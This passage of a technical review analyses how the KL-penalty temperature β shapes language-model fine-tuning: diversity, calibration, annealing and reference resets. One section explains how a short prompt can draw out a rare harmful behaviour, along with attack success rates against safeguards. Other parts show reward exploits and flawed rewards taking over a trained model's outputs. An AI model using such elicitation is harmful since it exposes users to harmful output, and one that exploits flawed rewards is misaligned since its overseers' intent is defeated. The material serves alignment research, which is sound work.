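This bonus never exceeds β/2, however many actions there are, and the best policy gives sufficiently bad actions exactly zero probability. With a million rivals and β = 0.1, that policy gives the excellent answer all the probability. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) points out that the advantage grows with the number of actions, although the optimization is slightly harder.

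The chi-squared penalty does not solve this problem, because it limits how much any answer's probability can grow. At β = 0.1, the excellent answer's probability could rise to only about 11 in a million.

### Long answers and long tasks

The number of mediocre answers grows exponentially with length. Suppose a task has L steps, the reference gives two continuations equal probability at each step, and only one of the 2^L paths is excellent. The table gives the β at which the target puts 90% of its probability on that path.

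| Steps | Reward of 1 for the whole path | Reward of 1 for each correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.11 |

When the only reward comes at the end of the task, β must fall in proportion to 1/L, where L is the length of the task. β can stay nearly constant only if the total reward at stake grows with L, as in the last column.

A better reference allows a much higher β. If it takes the right continuation 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps correctly in 37% of attempts, and a β of 1.8 is low enough to give the excellent path a majority. But for 1,000 steps, β must again be below 0.1.

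In tasks with several steps, a flat target can also lead an agent into bad situations because they leave many options open. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) constructed a small example in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. An agent first chooses between two states, then picks an action between −1 and 1. In the bad state, every action earns −1. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20.

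An agent that can aim precisely should choose the good state. But if we ignore a slight discount on later rewards, the soft value at β = 1 is 1 + log 0.2, or −0.61, for the good state and −1 + log 2, or −0.31, for the bad state, so the maximum-entropy agent prefers the bad state. It prefers the good state when β is below 2/log 10, about 0.87. This threshold follows from the same rule as before, with a reward gap of 2 and a range of acceptable actions ten times as wide in the bad state.

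In this example, Soft Actor-Critic learned the wrong choice, while PPO, a standard algorithm that does not count entropy as part of an action's value, learned the right one. Zhang and colleagues also proved that one can add states to any task so that its true best policy stays the same but the maximum-entropy policy becomes the worst one. They designed the added states to cause this failure, so the theorem does not show how often it arises naturally.

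Their simulations suggest that the problem does arise in tasks that demand precision. Soft Actor-Critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. Ignoring the entropy bonus in states where it strongly distorted the values mostly corrected the algorithm's mistakes with the vehicle and the quadrotor. But in three other tasks, including one with a hopping robot, the original algorithm beat PPO because the same distortion kept it from getting stuck in poor solutions.

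Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, suggest a simpler remedy: keep the entropy bonus when updating the policy but leave it out of the value estimates. The agent still acts somewhat randomly but no longer seeks out states for the randomness they will allow later. In their large set of experiments, this worked at least as well as the standard method.

### Can a prompt bring back a rare behaviour?

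A harmful behaviour that is rare on ordinary prompts may be common on others. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight a and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − a. A prompt is evidence about which component is generating the text. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of the bad component by the ratio of the prompt's probability under the bad component to its probability under the good one.

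Suppose that text from the bad component favours it over the good one by at least k nats per sentence on average, however long the text becomes. Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt of

(1/k) · ( log(1/a) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

sentences then makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad component. Here ε is the remaining difference, on a scale of behaviour from −1 to 1.

Because the required length depends on log(1/a), making a behaviour much rarer gives little protection. With k = 5 and ε = 0.1, a bad component with a weight of 1,400 in a million takes 2.1 sentences to bring out, and one with a weight of one in a million takes 3.5. Sampling n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/k sentences to the required length. Lowering β helps more steadily, since log(1/a) grows roughly in proportion to 1/β when β is low. However, no positive β makes the required length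 infinite.

To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. Prompting the original model with text from this copy turned the original's behaviour negative within a few sentences, close to the three their fitted values predicted. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated that k was about five times as large for the aligned model as for the version without alignment training. They conjecture that alignment makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

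The theorem depends heavily on the mixture assumption. If the harmful 1% consists of unrelated slips instead of a consistent way of writing, there may be no component for a prompt to select. The fine-tuned copy is only a substitute for a component that nobody can extract from the model. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence.

Later work reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, prove that, under their assumptions, an adversary who changes a prompt's wording but not its subject is likely to get a harmful answer. They assume that harmful answers remain possible after alignment, which they attribute to the KL penalty. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that some harm also gets past filters that can query the model only a limited number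 of times. Their measurements are weak evidence because they identified harm mainly by keywords.

### Do strong penalties hold back learning?

Experiments on reasoning have had mixed results. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with and without a KL penalty of β = 0.04. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and calibration error is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

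| Training | MATH accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| No penalty | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| CARE-RFT | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

The penalty halved the gain in mathematics but preserved truthfulness and most of the calibration. Two other algorithms and a 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

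The gain was probably smaller because the penalty slowed the model's progress towards the target, not because the target was too flat. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, β = 0.04 multiplies the odds of a right answer by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. The exact target would be right almost every time, even on problems that the reference solves once in a million attempts. Li and colleagues attribute the slow progress to the penalty's gradient, which grows without limit for tokens that are very unlikely under the reference and can overwhelm the reward.

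Their own method measures divergence from a mixture of 80% of the current model and 20% of the reference, so the log probability ratio between the current model and the mixture cannot exceed log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, for any token. This recovers nearly all of the gain in mathematics, but a bounded penalty no longer rules out answers that are impossible under the reference.

Other experiments found a smaller cost, or none:

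- *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing the penalty made relatively little difference to the reasoning performance of Qwen3-1.7B.
- *SpatialThinker* (2025) trained a model to reason about the positions of objects in images. A penalty of 0.01 gave the best overall accuracy, 73.7%, and removing it lowered performance noticeably, especially on three-dimensional tasks.
- In *APO* (2025), a model for images and text learned to reason faster without the penalty, but its performance later declined, while the model with the penalty kept improving and did better on general tests.

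The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty helped stability, but as training continued, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the target's flatness, because they measure where a run ended, which also depends on the optimizer and the number of steps.

### Errors inherited from the reference

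A flat target also preserves the reference model's mistakes. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that the KL penalty favours answers the reference model is already confident in.

Suppose the reference repeats a popular myth 95% of the time and gives the correct answer 5% of the time, and the reward is 0.5 higher for the correct answer. At β = 0.5, the target is correct only 13% of the time. It is correct more than half the time only when β is below 0.17, and at β = 0.1 it is correct 89% of the time. If the reward is the same for both answers, the target repeats the myth 95% of the time at any β. A target that is too flat also keeps the reference's leanings on questions of opinion, for the same reason.

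A KL penalty towards a stronger model can still transfer unwanted behaviour. *KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small reasoning model with a KL penalty towards a larger teacher instead of its own starting point. With a coefficient of 0.005, the small model's answers quickly grew longer and it earned less reward than with smaller coefficients, probably because more answers reached the length limit.

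But inheritance from the reference also protected truthfulness in Li and colleagues' experiments. The reward covered only mathematics, so only the reference preserved the model's other knowledge.

### A larger penalty for harm, or a lower β?

Developers who want less harm can lower β or raise the penalty for harmful answers. In the opening example, either lowering β from 0.5 to 0.108 or raising the penalty from 1 to 4.6 reduces harmful answers to one in a million, but the two changes affect everything else differently.

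Another prompt is a borderline question about the dose of a medicine. The reference answers it 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. The answer earns 0.5 more than a refusal for usefulness, but a harm classifier gives it a 30% chance of being harmful, so it loses 30% of the penalty. On a further prompt, a flaw in the reward gives a useless but harmless answer 1 point more than the other answers, and the reference produces that answer once in 10,000 attempts.

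| β | Penalty for harm | Harmful answers per million | Refusals of the borderline question | Useless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,400 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 0.108 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 1 | 39% | 0.07% |

Lowering β amplifies every difference in reward, including those that come from errors. Raising the harm penalty leaves the odds between any two answers with the same harm score unchanged, so it doesn't encourage the useless answer. But it makes harm count for more relative to usefulness, so the model refuses many more borderline questions. A larger penalty also doesn't prevent harm that the classifier misses.

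A developer can also treat safety as a separate constraint. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) trains separate models to score safety and requires the aligned model's average on each score to beat the reference model's by a chosen margin, while β stays the same. The constraint works like a penalty whose size depends on the margin. Because it applies only to averages, it does not by itself limit rare but severe failures.

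Another option is to change the reference only for harmful prompts. Su and colleagues compare the model's answer to a harmful prompt with the reference's answer to the same prompt plus a request to follow ethical standards. If the request reduces the reference's harmful answers from 10% to 1%, the odds of a harmful answer in the target fall by a factor of 11 at the same β.

They tested this in a version of DPO. On the HarmBench safety test, which combined direct requests with ten kinds of attack, the average success rate was 44% before preference training, 42% after ordinary DPO and 37% after their version. The improvement is modest, since more than a third of the attempts still succeeded. On MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, the scores were 6.3, 6.8 and 6.6, in the same order. Adding the request to every prompt, including harmless ones, made the model less safe.

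*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) separates the two kinds of prompt more completely. It trains the model to refuse harmful prompts and applies a KL penalty towards the original model only on harmless ones, to prevent excessive refusals. Both methods require someone to sort the prompts first, and a legitimate question mistakenly sorted as harmful loses the protection that the ordinary reference would have given it.

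## Does a low temperature cause the loss of diversity?

Models often give less varied answers after alignment training, which researchers call mode collapse. A low β causes part of this loss by turning small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Variety also shrinks when the reward is higher for conventional text, when the reference model already gives one of several good answers more probability than the others, and when training makes the model less varied than the target distribution. Raising β helps with only some of these causes.

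### Small differences in reward

GX-Chen and colleagues asked whether the standard target is itself diverse, meaning that it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1. By the log-ratio formula, the target makes the better answer exp(0.1/β) times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, this factor is about 10⁴³. The target then almost never produces the second answer, even if the gap of 0.1 was only noise in the reward.

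A higher β keeps both good answers, but too high a value also keeps the bad ones. Suppose the reference spreads its probability evenly over 100 answers, one with a reward of 1, one with 0.9 and 98 with 0. At β = 0.02, the best answer gets 99.3% of the probability. At β = 0.1, the two good answers get 73% and 27%, and the bad ones share 0.3%. At β = 0.5, the bad answers together get 88%. A suitable β exists here because the two good answers are much closer to each other in reward than to the rest.

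### Equally good answers

An automatic verifier usually gives every correct answer the same reward, and β does not change the odds between equally rewarded answers. If the reference gives one correct answer a probability of 9% and another 1%, the first is nine times as likely as the second under the target at any β.

If the rarer of two answers has the higher reward, exactly one value of β makes them equally likely, as in the simulation where their probabilities crossed at β = 0.132. A third good answer would usually need a different β to be as likely as either of them. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that β determines whether the model favors likely answers with lower rewards or rare answers with higher ones, but not how many good answers it keeps.

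Some researchers have tried to preserve variety by reversing the KL penalty. The usual penalty, KL(q‖p), is the "reverse" KL, and KL(p‖q) is the "forward" KL. Textbooks describe the reverse form as seeking a single peak and the forward form as covering all of them. This is true when the model is too simple to match the distribution, such as one bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks with either form, so what matters is the target that the penalty creates. With a forward penalty, the target is

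q(y) = β p(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they again keep the reference's odds of 9 to 1. With unequal rewards, the forward penalty is gentler but still concentrates the target. For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the second gets 29% at β = 0.1 and 0.5% at β = 0.001.

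GX-Chen and colleagues also proved that training with this penalty does not, in general, follow the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed distribution, so the intuition about covering all peaks does not apply.

### Levelling the target

Their remedy, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), edits the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely in the target. For each batch of sampled answers, the algorithm does the following:

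1. It selects the answers whose reward is at least a threshold τ.
2. Among these, it picks the answer z that the reference considers most likely, called the anchor.
3. It replaces the reward of each selected answer y with r(z) + β log [ p(z)/p(y) ].
4. It leaves all other rewards unchanged and runs the usual training update.

Dividing the new reward by β and exponentiating gives exp(r(z)/β) · p(z)/p(y). The target multiplies this by p(y), which cancels the denominator, so every selected answer has the same weight, p(z) exp(r(z)/β). In the example with correct answers at 9% and 1%, the rarer answer needs a bonus of β log 9 to match the more common one, which is 0.22 at β = 0.1 and 0.002 at β = 0.001.

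GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

In a second test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative requests from real chat logs. A reward model not used in training scored the results.

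| Training | Score from the separate reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward version clearly increased variety. Neither version improved over GRPO on a measure based on differences in meaning.

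The third test used a model that proposes drug molecules. MARA found 4% to 13% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a leading method for this task, on two reward functions with two thresholds each. Broader measures of chemical variety stayed about the same.

MARA depends heavily on the reward being accurate for answers above the threshold. In the earlier example where answer C is an exploit, the target at β = 1 gives C a probability of 5%. With τ = 1, MARA selects both B and C and raises C to 35%, and the mean true value falls from 0.41 to −0.35. MARA removes the reference's protection against rare answers, which is harmless when the reward checks whether a sum is correct but risky when the reward comes from a learned model. Like preference matching, MARA also favours ideas that can be phrased in many ways.

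### When training overshoots its target

The collapse in the 1-or-2 task was more severe than the target alone would suggest. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the exact target keeps the original model's odds between them. Unless those odds were already extreme, something in training must have shifted them.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They consider a model with one adjustable score per answer, trained to maximize expected reward. Each answer's score changes at the rate

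q(y) · [ r(y) − average reward ]

An answer that is already common therefore receives a larger push than an equally good rare one, which makes it more common still.

Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, and wrong answers make up the remaining 50%. A filter that only removed wrong answers would leave the correct ones at 60% and 40%. If we instead follow the equation exactly, treating the wrong answers as a single option, the first answer makes up 83% of the correct answers when wrong answers have fallen to 1%, and about 97% when they have fallen to 0.01%.

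Sinha and colleagues claim that this happens regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties. That is too strong, because their equation describes only the push from the reward. A KL penalty adds another push, and at any positive β the only optimum is the target, where the split is 60 to 40. But the penalty's push is weak at low temperatures. At β = 0.001, a model that always gives the first answer scores only 0.0005 less than the target on the training objective. A low β can therefore allow the model to collapse to one answer even though the target includes both.

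Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward r(y) by its current probability q(y). The training update treats q(y) as a fixed number, since otherwise it would cancel and the objective would be constant. Each score then changes at the rate r(y) − q(y) Σr, where Σr is the sum of all outcomes' rewards, so the scores stop changing when every probability is proportional to its reward. In practice, the algorithm estimates the probabilities from a group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples reach one correct outcome and 4 reach another, the outcomes' rewards of 1 become 1.33 and 4.

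A distribution proportional to the reward r is the usual target with a uniform reference, β = 1, and log r in place of r. It gives answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 almost equal probability, but mediocre answers can take up most of the probability if there are many of them. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand have 0.1, the best one gets only about 1% of the probability.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with many valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained model found. FlowRL is another method that aims to match a distribution based on reward.

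| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 11% | 61% |

The molecule results are harder to interpret. On one reward function at the stricter threshold, inverse scaling found 1,580 molecules, compared with 418 for REINVENT. But GX-Chen and colleagues reported 1,614 for REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, so much of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

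The method is also sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, with the lower limit on the estimated probabilities fixed at 0.2, the share found fell from 44% with groups of 16 to 26% with groups of 32. The method needs outcomes that recur within a group. Sixteen different essays would each have an estimated probability of 1/16, so the scaling would not change their relative rewards.

### Do annotators prefer typical text?

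A reward can also reduce variety by favouring answers that the reference already finds likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of mode collapse to a "typicality bias" in annotators, who tend to prefer familiar text. They cite psychological research showing that people like what they have seen before and find easily read statements more credible. In their model, the learned reward is

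r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

where u is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. The target is then proportional to

p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( u(y)/β )

This is a tempered reference with an exponent above 1. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and two equally good answers with reference odds of 3 to 1 end up with odds of 9 to 1. Here β does matter for equally good answers, because their rewards are no longer equal. Raising β brings the exponent back towards 1. A more accurate reward model does not help, because the bias is in the preferences it learns. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point and adds that more preference data does not remove the problem.

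To measure α, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people rated the more typical one as more helpful on average. The estimated α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5.

These numbers need to be converted before they go into the exponent, because they are based on log-probability per token and the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057, so the exponent is 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 1.57 at β = 0.01. Without the conversion, the exponent at β = 0.1 would be 6.7. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so part of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

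The proposed remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average diversity of jokes rose from 30.0 to 62.5, that of stories from 22.2 to 34.7 and that of poems from 11.4 to 21.9. For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list, since five jokes without probabilities already scored 58.8. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. With either prompt, the trained model can still produce varied answers, even if separate requests keep returning the same one.

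Some changes in variety occur before any reward or β is involved. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that after training on example answers, a model's own answers can be less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and dataset.

### Sharpening without a task reward

If training mainly raises the reference distribution to a power, the task reward may contribute little. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* by training models on mathematics problems with two rewards. One was the correctness of the answer. The other was the answer's log-probability under the original model, which makes likely answers more likely without using any information about correctness. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition.

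| Training | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 45.6% |
| Sharpening, best checkpoint | 35.4% | 60.0% |
| Sharpening, end of training | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Correctness, β = 0.01 | 36.9% | 56.7% |
| Correctness, β = 0.0001 | 45.3% | 71.1% |
| Correctness, no penalty | 40.9% | 66.7% |

Sharpening helped at first and then did serious damage. The training reward rose throughout, so the optimizer was working and the target was bad. Each additional token lowers an answer's log-probability, so the most likely complete answers tend to be very short. On an easier test, Math-500, sharpening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 38% to 2%. When Mittal and colleagues calculated log-probabilities over a fixed number of tokens, which removed the advantage of short answers, accuracy rose to 45% instead.

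With a correctness reward, the lower β gave better results in both columns, so a low temperature need not reduce the variety that matters for solving problems, at least within 16 attempts. But the test is small, and the last column does not show whether the correct solutions differed from each other.

A low β helped even when the reference was badly tempered. When Mittal and colleagues raised the reference to the fourth power and added the correctness reward, single-attempt accuracy rose from 24% at β = 0.01 to 40% at β = 0.0001, where the stronger reward outweighed the preference for short answers.

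### Can a higher sampling temperature restore confidence?

A model that concentrates on one answer also appears more certain of it, so its confidence can exceed its accuracy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that a preference-trained model was badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that raising the sampling temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

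A tempered reference would explain the result. If training raises each option's probability to the power 2.5 and renormalizes, a confidence of 70% in one of two options becomes 89%, and sampling at T = 2.5 returns it to 70%. If the reward favoured particular options for other reasons, changing the temperature would not undo its effect as exactly. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no single temperature could correct.

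Newer measurements support that warning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the series of training stages that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but calibration error rose by 13.1 points. Calibration error started at 6% for both Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 4B, then rose to 8% for Llama and 38% for Gemma, so one T would not suit both. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. Because these comparisons cover several training stages, they do not isolate the effect of β.

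The correctness reward encourages overconfidence. Suppose that on a group of questions the model cannot tell apart, option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%. Always choosing A earns more reward on average than choosing A 60% of the time and B 40%. If the reference is calibrated, the best policy has odds of 1.5 · exp(0.2/β) for A. Its confidence in A is therefore 65% at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.04, although A is right only 60% of the time. Lowering β worsens the error, but the cause is that the reward gives no credit for well-calibrated uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related problem: most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining.

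*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration when one objective includes both. Its proposed method, which trains the two separately, matched GRPO's accuracy and had the best calibration of the methods compared.

Changing the temperature also cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) tried using temperature to correct the confidence that a model trained on verifiable rewards stated on medical exam questions. The best T was about 47.9, which compressed confidence values between 0.5 and 1 into a range from 0.50 to 0.62. Their order did not change, so the correction did not help decide which questions the model should decline to answer. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had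 more success by predicting a separate temperature for each token, which improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods.

Miscalibration can also arise without alignment training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question at T = 1, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models without alignment training were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they reasoned step by step first, even though no β was involved. The researchers suggest this is because a model can adjust its confidence only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer.

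### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What goes wrong | Main cause | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly higher reward takes nearly all the probability | Low β | Raise β or level the rewards |
| A rare correct answer stays rarer than a common one | Reference | Edit the rewards or the reference |
| Conventional text beats equally good alternatives | Reward, amplified by low β | Correct the reward or raise β |
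| Likely but very short answers take over | Tempered reference | Use a smaller exponent or a stronger task reward |
| Equally rewarded answers move away from the reference's odds | Optimizer, with little resistance at low β | Change the update rule or strengthen the penalty |
| Confidence exceeds accuracy | Reward, amplified by low β | Train confidence separately |

The log-ratio formula can help a developer tell whether lost diversity comes from the target or from training. The developer can calculate the target odds between two answers from the reference probabilities and the rewards used in training, then compare them with the trained model's odds. If they match, a different optimizer will not restore the lost variety. If the trained model's odds are much more lopsided, the target does not explain all of the loss.

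## Should the temperature change during training?

If the reference and the reward stay fixed, the final target depends only on the last value of β. A run that cools from β = 1 to β = 0.1 ends with the same target as a run that uses 0.1 throughout, so cooling can help only by making that target easier to reach. The word "annealing" can refer to lowering β gradually to reach a sharp target without getting stuck, adjusting it to hold the divergence from the reference near a goal, or varying it across the data so that some examples count more than others.

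### Why simulated annealing has to cool slowly

Simulated annealing is a search method from the 1980s that repeatedly proposes a small random change to its current answer. It accepts any change that raises the reward, and accepts a change that lowers the reward by d with probability exp(−d/β). If β is constant and each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the search eventually visits every answer in proportion to exp(r/β), which is the target for a uniform reference. Simulated annealing starts at a high β, where it accepts most changes, and lowers β so that it settles on the best answer.

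The search can get stuck at a local optimum, an answer that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. If escaping requires reward to fall by d, the chance of escape at each step is about exp(−d/β), where β is the temperature. If β = c/log t at step t, this chance is about t^(−d/c).

With c = d, the chance at step t is 1/t. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so the search eventually escapes. With c = d/2, the chance is 1/t², and all the chances after step 100 add up to only about 0.01. A search that is still in the trap then will probably stay there forever. Bruce Hajek proved in 1988 that a search with this schedule finds the best answer with probability approaching one only if c is at least the depth of the deepest trap.

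Such cooling is extremely slow. If the deepest trap has a depth of 1, β reaches 0.1 after about 22,000 steps and 0.05 after about 485 million. Most users cool faster and lose the guarantee. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to training a language model, where each step changes the probabilities of many answers at once. But training can also get stuck, and cooling in stages can help for other reasons.

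### Small steps towards a sharp target

One reason to lower the temperature gradually is sampling noise. A developer could try to reach a sharp target in one jump by sampling answers from the reference, weighting each by exp(r/β) and training on the weighted samples, but a few high-reward samples would get nearly all the weight. If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, n weighted samples give only about as much information as n · exp(−σ²/β²) unweighted ones. With σ = 1 and β = 0.25, it takes about 9 million weighted samples to match one unweighted sample.

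*Discrete Tilt Matching* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) avoids this by raising the inverse temperature 1/β from zero in steps of size h. It trains masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens in any order. Computing the probability of a whole answer is impractical for these models, which rules out many standard training objectives. At each step, the method samples from the current model, weights each sample by exp(h·r) and trains the model to fill in masked parts of the weighted samples. Multiplying exp(a·r) by exp(h·r) gives exp((a + h)·r), so each step moves the target from an inverse temperature of a to a + h.

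In the Gaussian example, sixteen steps of h = 0.25 reach β = 0.25, and the effective sample size at each step is 94% of the number of samples drawn. The method reduces the noise further by mixing the current model's predictions into the training signal without changing the optimum.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of step size, h, by training a model to find paths through a maze, with a higher reward for staying away from the centre. With h = 2.5, the model earned more reward and kept a wider variety of paths than with h = 7.5 and the same total computation. With the larger steps, or without the noise reduction, the model mostly produced a few nearly identical paths.

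Very small steps can also hurt, because each stage leaves some error and the errors accumulate. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a total, h = 6 did better than 1.5, 3 or 12 with the same amount of computation. The model trained with h = 6 solved 81.3% of the problems, compared with 16.8% for the original model and 70.7% for the best competing method. It also kept the rare skill of solving problems that need multiplication or division. Accuracy on those problems rose from 1.95% to 2.78%, while the competing method's fell to zero. These results show that step size matters, but the comparison with competing methods does not isolate the effect of cooling.

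KDRL, which trains a small reasoning model with a KL penalty towards a larger teacher, uses a simpler schedule. Xu and colleagues lowered β by 0.00005 per step, from 0.005 to a minimum of 0.001, over 80 steps. The model therefore imitates the teacher closely at first and gives more weight to reward later. The schedule averaged 57.2% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for a constant β of 0.002. It did better on five of the six and 1.1 points worse on the other. Its average was also higher than with constants of 0.001 and 0.005, but the gain of 0.4 points over 0.002 is small.

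### Resetting the reference also cools the target

Some training pipelines keep β constant but periodically replace the reference with the current model. Suppose that each round of training reaches its target exactly. With the original reference p₀, the model after round k is

pₖ(y) ∝ pₖ₋₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting the same formula for pₖ₋₁, then for pₖ₋₂ and so on, gives

pₖ(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β)

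This is the target for the original reference at a temperature of β/k. Resets therefore lower the effective temperature even though β never changes. If β differs between rounds, the effective inverse temperature is the sum of 1/β over the rounds. The same applies to DPO, where each further round on the same votes again multiplies the model's odds by the vote odds raised to the power 1/β.

The table shows four rounds of the three-answer example at β = 1. The last column uses the version in which C is an exploit with a true value of −2.

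| Round | Equivalent β without resets | Probability of C | Divergence from the latest reference (nats) | Divergence from the original (nats) | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 1.59 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 2.68 | −0.94 |

The penalty measures at most 0.18 nats in each round, so a developer would need to measure the divergence from the original model to see the total of 2.68 nats. In practice, rounds often stop before reaching their targets, in which case k resets lower the temperature by less than a factor of k.

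Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why it can be worthwhile to train toward several mild targets before the final one. Ordinary training can make the best answer rarer even while the average reward rises, a problem they call coverage collapse.

For example, suppose the reference gives the best answer 10% of the time, a decent answer 80% and a bad one 10%, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, training initially raises the decent answer's score more than the best answer's, because the decent answer is so common. The best answer's probability therefore falls at first, even though it is never lower in the exact target than under the reference. The KL penalty does not prevent this fall, because its gradient is zero while the model still equals the reference.

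In one constructed worst case, the reference gives the best answer at least one time in six, but training with exact gradients makes that answer exponentially rare before it recovers. The number of steps needed grows exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is the allowed shortfall in reward. This happens at any fixed β, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal model is also too weak to stop the collapse. With resets, each round can use a penalty strong enough to keep training stable. For a simplified model that learns weights on fixed features, Huang and colleagues proved that the number of steps then grows only polynomially.

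Several recent reasoning pipelines reset the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarts the optimizer, to keep the KL penalty from dominating the loss. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the ProRL method does the same because training against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps. Huang and colleagues also cite DeepSeek's training as an example, and show that the method behind the Kimi models resets the reference implicitly.

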